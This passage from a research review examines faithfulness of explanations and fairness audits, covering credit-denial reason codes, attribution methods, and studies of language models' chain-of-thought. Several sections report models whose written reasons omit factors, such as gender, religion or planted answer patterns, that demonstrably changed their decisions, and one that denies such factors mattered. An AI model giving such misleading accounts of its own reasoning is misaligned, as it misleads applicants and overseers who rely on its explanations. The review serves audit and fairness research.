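Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics disagree because the idea of faithfulness is incomplete. Everyone agrees that an explanation should accurately represent the model, but a list of inputs or weights can be read as more than one claim about the model. If an explanation for a loan refusal lists "postcode", it could mean that the postcode was enough for the refusal, or that the lender would have approved the applicant without it.

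They rewrite eight metrics in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

where e is the explanation. A metric's designer chooses which altered inputs ω to try (ν), which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (ℓ), and how to combine the results (𝒜). Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for example, alter different inputs and count opposite responses as favourable. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics share a concept of faithfulness but complete it differently, so a tester should choose the version that suits the explanation's purpose.

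This seems right for the eight metrics, but the framework covers only metrics that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and any view that an explanation must match the model's internal computation. It is therefore less surprising that the eight metrics share a concept.

Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse, which has to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from the lending regulation left this requirement in place.

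In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons listed in a credit denial notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley attribution to divide among them the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

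Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the choices in this method, one of which is the reference applicant. Suppose a lender adds up points, and a refused applicant has 60 for income and 50 for debts. Compared with people who barely qualify, who have 62 and 70, her main problem is debts. Compared with a very strong applicant, who has 95 and 75, it seems to be income. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice should explain why she didn't qualify and help her qualify next time. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses an applicant at the 75th percentile on every input.

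The other choice is how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In one example, a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley attribution splits the 4 equally, giving each half of the combination 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

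An alternative is to rank each factor by how much changing it alone would help. This fails when either of two problems is enough for a refusal, as with the example lender, because fixing only one wouldn't help and so neither would count as a reason. Shapley attribution handles this case better because, compared with an approved applicant, it attributes half of the refusal to each factor. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that works in both situations, and leave it to anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to justify it.

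Some of this is easy to settle for the lender's letter. By any of these methods, the letter gives a false reason to a high earner outside the favoured postcode. It gives a true but incomplete reason to an applicant with a low income and an unfavoured postcode, who might spend years raising her income only for the lender to refuse her again because of her postcode.

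## Do accurate explanations reveal that a model is unfair?

Suppose the example lender replaces its misleading letter with accurate Shapley attributions. A refused high earner outside the favoured postcode learns that her income contributed +0.125 and her postcode −0.375. There is no attribution for her group, because group is not one of the model's inputs. She could infer a disparate impact only if she knew that a far larger share of group A than of group B lives in the favoured postcode.

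An auditor who has every applicant's attributions and group can learn more. The attribution for postcode averages +0.15 in group A and −0.15 in group B, and the attribution for income averages zero in both. The 0.30 difference for postcode accounts for the whole 30-point gap in approval rates, so the auditor can correctly trace the gap to postcode. But an auditor who knows everyone's group could have found the gap just by comparing approval rates, so the attributions only help to explain it.

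Explanations can sometimes reveal unfairness that approval rates hide. For example, the odd lender described earlier approves 40% of each group, but counterfactual explanations would show that a refused high earner from group A could get approved by moving into the favoured postcode, and one from group B by moving out of it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, calls this "procedural bias", where a model judges groups by different criteria even if the outcomes are equal. The survey also reports that explanations can be made to look innocent even when the model discriminates.

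### Attributions for identity words

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions can identify biased decisions in hate-speech detection. The models had to decide whether online comments that mention a race, gender or religion were toxic. Two of the five models, BERT and RoBERTa, were older classifiers that the researchers trained for the task, and the other three were small language models that they prompted. The main test had three steps:

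1. Run a swap test on each comment by replacing the words for one group with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian".
2. Use an explanation method to give each word in the original comment an attribution, and record the largest one, ignoring its sign, among the identity words.
3. Calculate the correlation between the results of the first two steps across many comments.

The result of the swap test for a comment x is its "individual unfairness",

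$$IU(x)=\left|f(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g'}f\left(x^{(g')}\right)\right|$$

where f is the probability of the model's original answer, and the sum covers the versions of the comment that mention each of the k other groups.

Wang and colleagues compared 16 variants of explanation methods. For BERT and race, one of the best was occlusion, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. Its correlation with the swap test was 0.62, or 0.66 when the researchers ignored the sign of each attribution. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the best correlation was 0.32, from methods based on gradients. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley attributions, reached 0.21 for BERT and 0.02 for Qwen3-4B.

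The attributions separated biased predictions from unbiased ones quite well, despite a correlation of only 0.32. Among the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions with the largest gradient attributions for identity words, swapping the group changed the probability by 5.02 points on average, compared with 0.09 points in the other half. Asking the model was much less reliable. Qwen3-4B answered that bias had influenced 86 of the 4,000 predictions, but the swap changed those 86 less than the rest.

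Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can effectively detect biased predictions. This seems right for the best methods, although the result is less surprising for occlusion, because deleting an identity word is similar to replacing it. A tester who has the list of identity words can also run the swap test directly.

The explanations were much less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues made several versions of each model, including some designed to be less biased, and ranked them by the average attribution for identity words. No explanation method consistently ranked the versions as well as a swap test on the same comments, which ranked the versions of the language models perfectly. They suspect that debiasing changes the attributions themselves, so the same attribution means different things in different versions. Neither the attributions nor fairness measured on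 those comments did better than chance at ranking the versions by their gaps in error rates between groups.

Attributions can also help reduce bias. Training models with a penalty for large attributions on identity words lowered several measures of bias, usually with little loss of accuracy. A model trained this way might still be biased while its attributions look harmless, so the researchers repeated the detection test on the retrained BERT models. Occlusion and most of the better gradient methods still worked. Methods based on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different words) became much worse, particularly when training had penalised attention. An auditor should therefore avoid checking a model with the same explanation method that its developer used to train it.

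### Why faithfulness scores are a poor guide to fairness

A natural way to choose an explanation method for a fairness audit is to pick the one with the best faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between those scores and the ability to detect bias. These are some of their results for BERT and race:

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Correlation with the swap test |
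|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.77 | 6.16 | 0.06 |

DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, was the most faithful method by both metrics, but attention was better at detecting bias. The two occlusion methods make the same measurements, but one ignores their sign. This makes its comprehensiveness score much worse, probably because the words it ranks as most important include some that count against the decision, and removing those makes the model more confident. The direction in which an identity word pushes the decision doesn't matter for detecting bias. A very bad faithfulness score may still indicate that a method detects bias poorly, since the two methods with the worst sufficiency for BERT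 were also the worst at detecting bias.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Faithfulness metrics score an explanation on every word in a comment, so it can score well even if it is wrong about the one word that names a group. The metrics also measure the effect of removing words, whereas the swap test replaces them. Suppose a model is more likely to label a comment toxic if it mentions any religion. Removing "Muslim" changes the output, so a faithful explanation gives the word a large attribution. But replacing it with "Christian" doesn't change the output, so the model treats the two religions alike.

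An auditor who uses explanation quality as a fairness check might choose the method with the best faithfulness scores, find small attributions for race, and wrongly conclude that race hardly affects the decisions. Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes what the model does, so the auditor would still have to judge whether the model is fair.

Faithfulness can also change when fairness does not. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which human-rights articles a court case involved. They trained a second version with a penalty intended to reduce stereotypes. Over five training runs, the average gap in predictions between ethnic groups barely changed, from 0.119 to 0.117, and the gap for gender went from 0.149 to 0.156. Sufficiency,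 a measure of faithfulness, worsened in every run, rising from 0.128 to 0.170 on average when the test kept the top 5% of the text. A penalty based on randomly paired words had similar effects.

El Kacemi and colleagues could not test whether the explanation scores would respond to a real improvement in fairness, because the penalty in this experiment never made the model fairer. They also used a crude, keyword-based measure of gender that put 931 of the 1,000 test cases in one group.

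### Explanations that are worse for one group

The lender's original letter gives low income as the reason for every refusal. This is false for 50 of the 300 refused applicants in group A (17%) and for 200 of the 450 in group B (44%), so the same letter is much less accurate for group B.

Popoola and Sheppard describe two simple measures of such gaps. If q is the quality of an explanation and τ is the lowest acceptable quality, then

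$$\Delta\text{REF}=\left|P(q\ge\tau\mid A)-P(q\ge\tau\mid B)\right|\qquad \Delta\text{VEF}=\left|E[q\mid A]-E[q\mid B]\right|$$

The first measure compares the groups' shares of acceptable explanations, and the second compares their average quality. If a true letter scores 1 and a false one scores 0, both measures are 0.28 for the lender's refused applicants. They can differ when explanations can also score between 0 and 1. For example, if every explanation scores 0.81 in one group and 0.79 in the other, and an acceptable explanation must score at least 0.8, the first measure is 1 and the second is 0.02.

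In real data, the gaps vary a lot. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested explanations that use a simple model to imitate a complex one. The two models' agreement differed between groups by up to 7% across four datasets. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also compared properties such as stability, and found that gaps were more likely when the model being explained was complex and non-linear. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that leaving out relevant variables and shifts in the data both widened the gaps, especially for neural networks. Changing the explanation method may therefore not be enough to close a gap.

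Some models' explanations differ little between demographic groups. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) studied a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The model's accuracy varied between groups much more than the areas its explanations highlighted did. However, the comparison used only images that the model had classified correctly, so it can't show whether explanations of the model's mistakes differ between groups.

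Language models can add gaps when they turn attributions into readable text. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write explanations for 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education. The models received each person's data and three largest Shapley attributions. Different versions of the prompt stated, omitted or swapped the person's protected attributes.

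The largest errors came from what the researchers call plausible falsehoods. In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, presumably because short experience sounds like a weakness. This level of experience applied to 53% of women and 26% of men. As a result, the explanation correctly stated whether the most important input counted for or against the person for 37% of women and 70% of men.

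The model made this error because of the person's experience, so hiding their sex would not reliably fix it. The lender's postcode involves the same mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models, showed no significant gaps in faithfulness between groups, and all 19 significant gaps came from the other three models.

Some differences between groups remained even with more faithful models, though. When the prompt stated race, 38% of non-white law-school applicants received a disclaimer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that race or gender had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their share to 10%. The disclaimers used up space in explanations limited to 250 words, which left non-white applicants with less information about the decision. Their explanations mentioned 14.7% of the less important inputs when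 the prompt stated race and 28.0% when it did not.

GPT-4.1 also wrote explanations in a less positive tone for boys than for girls, and when girls were relabelled as boys, the tone dropped to the boys' level. Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most differences in content and tone, but differences in faithfulness remained. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the written explanations separately from the model and its attributions.

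*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found differences in how language models justify decisions about different groups. The disadvantaged groups and the type of disadvantage varied with the protected attribute, so an average over all attributes could hide these differences.

### Do people notice the bias?

Even an accurate explanation helps only if someone understands it and acts on it. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an early large experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

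The study found that a standard AI model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinicians were asked to make a diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how well they would have detected bias if asked to look for it.

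*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to the example lender. In it, 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men but only 40% of women. For some participants, the model used gender directly. For others, it used the applicant's university, and a women's college counted against the applicant. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the model's prediction.

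Charts that listed gender helped people notice the unfairness, but those that listed university did not. In both cases, people who saw a chart accepted fewer women than people who didn't. Some seem to have treated the chart as information about the applicants. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". A loan officer who sees a large negative attribution for a postcode could similarly conclude that people who live there are bad risks.

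The charts made predictions more accurate, but this is a weak defence of them because the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid less often. Agreeing with a bias against women therefore improved accuracy.

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule. They also told some participants in the university condition which colleges were attended mostly by women. In that condition, disclosure led participants who saw charts to accept more women, whether or not it included the colleges. For those who saw no charts, learning about both the bias and the colleges helped them recognise the unfairness but did not significantly change their decisions.

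Disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts, since people who had both charts and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. On average, participants still made fairer decisions than the model did alone.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small study in which six annotators rated how far a model's predictions seemed to rely on racial bias, using 48 comments and six explanation methods. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the swap test when they used occlusion without signs, and 0.40 when they used attention. The correlation was only 0.12 for the method they rated easiest to interpret. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. But it suggests that an auditor shouldn't choose an explanation method just because people find it clear.

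### Can both groups make the recommended changes?

Popoola and Sheppard propose that the average cost of making the change that a counterfactual explanation recommends should be about the same in each group:

$$E[c(x)\mid A]\approx E[c(x)\mid B]$$

where c is the cost for applicant x. Nothing in the usual way of finding counterfactuals guarantees this, because a small change to the inputs may be a large change to someone's life. The example lender's refused applicants would need these changes:

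| Change needed for approval | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income only | 200 | 50 |
| Favoured postcode only | 50 | 200 |
| Both | 50 | 200 |
| Total refused | 300 | 450 |

A third of the refused applicants in group A would have to move house, compared with 89% in group B. If moving takes three times as much effort as raising one's income, the average effort is 1.8 units in group A and 3.2 in group B. If raising one's income takes three times as much effort as moving, the averages are 2.8 and 2.6, and group A is slightly worse off. A tester therefore can't tell which group has the harder task without evidence of how hard each change would be.

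The same change can also be harder for one group than for another. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of an explanation that an applicant would need to earn $15,000 more, which may be correct but out of reach for someone who faces barriers in the job market. A tester who assumes that the same income rise is equally hard for everyone would miss this.

Equal average costs would not make the lender fair either, because the average covers only refused applicants, and the lender refuses 60% of group A and 90% of group B.

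## Do a language model's written reasons show what moved its decision?

When a language model decides on a loan application and writes out its reasons, a tester can check those reasons with a counterfactual test. The tester changes one factor, such as the applicant's religion, and sees whether the decision changes. If it does, but the model's reasoning doesn't mention that factor, the reasoning is at best incomplete.

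The example lender's original letter fails this test because changing the postcode can reverse a decision, but the letter mentions only income. Swapping an applicant's group still changes nothing, so the test shows that the letter is false but doesn't detect the disparate impact.

### Planted patterns and swapped candidates

Much of this work follows a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the Turpin team's experiments. The team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the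 pattern.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to a fairness test. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations usually cited age and skills and never mentioned gender.

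Matton and colleagues score explanations by having a second language model list the factors in a question and then change or remove each one. They measure how much each edit shifts the probabilities of the first model's answers, and how often that model's explanations imply that the factor mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements, so a perfect score is 1.

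In one question, two men volunteer at a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements, a rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to identify who is "generally incompetent".

| Factor | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: how often cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: how often cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
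| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models nearly always answered that the question was too ambiguous to settle. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had evidently made the models more cautious, probably because of their safety training. A factor that a model's explanation omits can therefore guard against stereotypes. GPT-3.5 also scored a fairly good 0.72, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth.

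On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. With so few questions, the uncertainty is large (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5's 0.75), so the ranking of the models is not reliable.

### An automatic search for unmentioned factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a much larger search for factors that change decisions about people without appearing in the reasoning. It works as follows:

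1. Software sorts the applications into 10 clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might affect a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's answers.
2. For each factor, a language model writes instructions for adding and removing it, and produces pairs of applications that differ in that factor. Another model looks for unintended differences. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed factors.
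3. The tested model decides on the unedited applications. The search drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of them.
4. The model then decides on both versions of each pair, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs favour one version. The search also drops a factor here if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.

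Testing many factors will produce some apparent effects by chance. With 50 factors, two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold even if none had any effect. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of factors, giving 0.1% for 50 factors. They also check the results at every stage, which creates more chances for a false alarm, so they set an even stricter threshold in the early stages.

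A factor counts as cited only if it appears as part of the justification. Repeating the applicant's details is not enough, but a statement that the factor played no role counts.

The researchers applied the search to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives the number of models in which each factor changed decisions but stayed below the 30% limit.

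| Task | Favoured women | Favoured racial or ethnic minorities | Other factors | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish (1) | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) | 1.5 to 6.0 points |
| University admissions | 3 | 4 | None | 2.6 to 6.0 points |

The effects of gender and race were all in the same direction, as Gao and colleagues found for most recent models. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found gender and race effects by hand on the same résumés.

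In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion instead of a majority one. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

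Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. For example, an employer might reasonably value an applicant's Spanish even though this job description didn't list it. The researchers recommend treating each result as a candidate for further investigation rather than a finding of discrimination.

The positive control used a model instructed to favour or penalise certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly dropped all the open ones. However, the search can only find factors that the first language model proposes.

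They also describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, because the strict thresholds exclude borderline cases. That is a good reason to think they missed some factors, but not that they underestimated the effects they found, since a strict threshold tends to select effects that happened to look large in the sample.

### Problems with the 30% threshold

Some decisions flip because of wording or randomness, and there is no reason for the written reasoning to mention religion in those cases, so the 12.4% figure looks worse than it is. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs received different decisions, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. If the 130 were noise, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves only about 90 caused by religion.

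A model that cited religion every time it mattered would then have cited it in about 26% of the discordant pairs. That is below the 30% limit, so the search would have flagged even that model. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs, only about half of 26%, which suggests that it left religion out of its written reasons for at least half the decisions that religion changed.

Counting denials as citations causes the opposite error. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan. If the background did change the decision, this statement is more misleading than silence, but the search would still count the background as cited. Grok's unusually low number of unmentioned factors is therefore not good evidence that its reasoning is honest.

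### Do the reasons help an observer predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by their usefulness. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

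$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Acc is the observer's accuracy. If an explanation raises it from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%.

The example lender's letter scores zero. Suppose the observer sees a refused application and must predict the decision after either the income or the postcode changes. Always predicting another refusal is right in two thirds of cases. An observer who believes the letter instead predicts approval whenever a low income becomes high. This is right for applicants in the favoured postcode and wrong for an equal number outside it, so accuracy stays at two thirds. A letter that stated the lender's whole rule would score 1.

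Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, the second question was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. All 18 models' explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%).

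This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but much weaker evidence that models know why they decided as they did. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Across the five families, the substitutes provided about 90% of the benefit. The observers were therefore helped mostly by reasoning that another capable model could have supplied.

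Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 had the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

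In the income data, changes to sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations more common. This is only mildly reassuring, because an explanation can't be very misleading about a feature that rarely affects the answer.

The measure is an average, and it varied from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. The main tests covered only choices between two options, mostly based on short profiles. Mayne and colleagues caution that the measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

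A language model's explanations may help people predict its answers less than they help AI judges. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In the same study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong AI judge and 31 for a weak one.

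### Biased reasoning and biased answers

A reader can also check written reasons for signs of prejudice. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how well biased reasoning predicts biased answers. They gave five small open models questions about 11 kinds of social bias, and a larger model judged whether the reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

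An auditor who only read the reasoning would therefore miss many biased answers. But the study counted every wrong answer as biased, including simple mistakes, which probably lowered the correlations. The reasoning clearly had some influence on the answers. When the researchers gave the models' own biased reasoning back to them, their answers became more biased, and unbiased reasoning generally made them less biased.

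### Reasoning models

Evidence is mixed on whether models trained to reason at length before answering reveal more of what moved their decisions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but notes that the study used only one kind of hint. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned factors in loan decisions for the reasoning model QwQ-32B as for a related model without such training.

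Tests with planted hints may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that improved results by 35 points in a hint test but by only 2 on more general questions. The paper's own system looks for unexpected behaviour on a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In reasoning models, it found many cases where the cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

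Longer reasoning can also change the decisions. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three reasoning models by swapping race or sex, with reasoning on and off. Across 41,404 matched pairs, turning reasoning on removed 620 flips (pairs where the swap changed the decision) and created 3,508, raising the flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%. The new flips went in both directions (1,638 one way and 1,870 the other), so the effect on gaps between groups was small and inconsistent.

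Pan and colleagues ran the models without random sampling, so it can't explain the new flips. But changing one word may redirect a long chain of reasoning, whatever the word means. Without a paraphrase baseline, it is unclear how many of the new flips were related to race or sex.

Mayne and colleagues tested models released as recently as late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They found no clear link between size and faithfulness among proprietary models, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models give more faithful explanations.

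### How both sets of results can be true

The prediction test covers everything that affects a model's answers, while the search for unmentioned factors examines one factor at a time. Suppose a model decides mainly on income and debts, and explains this accurately. Its explanations raise an observer's accuracy in predicting its decisions from 70% to 80%, which removes a third of the observer's errors. Suppose also that swapping the applicant's religion changes 4% of the model's decisions, but its explanations never mention religion. If religion differs in a tenth of the observer's questions, the omission causes errors in only about 0.4% of all the questions. This would barely change the result of the prediction test, but a swap test on a few thousand applications could detect religion's effect if most of the changes went in one direction.

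A fairness audit usually concerns a specific attribute with a small effect, so a good prediction score can't replace a swap test for that attribute.

Reasoning can also help produce a decision without mentioning every factor that influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They then took the reasoning that didn't mention this hint and gave it back to the models with the hint removed from the question. The professor's answer still became more likely, so the reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence. Something similar may have happened in the loan case. The applicant's religion could have affected whether Claude Sonnet 4 described the debts as insurmountable, and that description could then have led to the refusal. The stated reason would be genuine, but the applicant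 would not learn why the model judged the same debts differently.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many omissions only make an explanation incomplete, because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. When a hint came from a professor and they sampled 16 explanations per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. When hints were in the prompt's metadata or marked by black squares, sampling more explanations hardly raised the chance that the small models would mention them.

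Even the 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a loan applicant normally receives only one explanation. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still produce at least one mention 89% of the time.

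## Do test results hold once a system is in use?

A swap test gives a result for one model, one prompt and one set of applications. An employer who uses the model will write a different prompt, probably describe the company, and receive applications the tester never saw. Each of these differences can change the result.

### Adding an employer's details to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran swap tests with and without such details. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, added names and pronouns that signalled race and sex, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the researchers averaged the results over all four.

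The simple version of the test contained little else. The realistic version added the company's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

In the simple version, the gap between Black and White candidates was about 2 percentage points or less for all four open models. With details about Meta added, it rose to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also looked unbiased, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any realistic setting was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the same direction Gao and colleagues found in most recent models.

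The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from the Meta careers page text, which suggests that those passages did not cause them. Details about General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the researchers added the quota. So an employer can't assume a result for one prompt will apply to another.

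Part of the difference between the two versions may come from how many candidates were borderline. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple version and 40% in the realistic one. If a name shifts the log-odds of a yes by a small, fixed amount, the resulting gap in acceptance rates is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the overall acceptance rate. This is 0.11 at 87% and 0.24 at 40%, so the same shift would turn a gap of 2 points into one of about 4. The actual gap was 11 points, so the added details probably increased the shift too. Testers should still try to match the acceptance rate the employer will use.

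Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another experiment, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the patterns in the open models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White names. This suggests that race was at least part of the cause, though the models may also have been responding to other differences between the colleges.

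The models' written reasons revealed none of this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, on the grounds that skills from government work were transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

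The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues later used the same résumés in their search for unmentioned factors and again found effects that favoured women and minority candidates. Their models included the newer Grok 4.1 Fast. But *Minimal But Conditional* added language about "culture fit" and still found very small effects. Realistic context can bring out a bias, but it doesn't always do so.

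### Systems that cannot judge candidates

Suppose the example lender replaced its rule with a lottery that approved a random 25% of applicants. On average, both groups would have the same approval rate and the same error rates, so the lottery would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, but it wouldn't help the lender decide who can repay.

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms, first for bias with matched résumés and then for competence with résumés including some that didn't fit the job and some with manipulated keywords. Several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster calls this problem the "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a system looks unbiased because it can't tell candidates apart.

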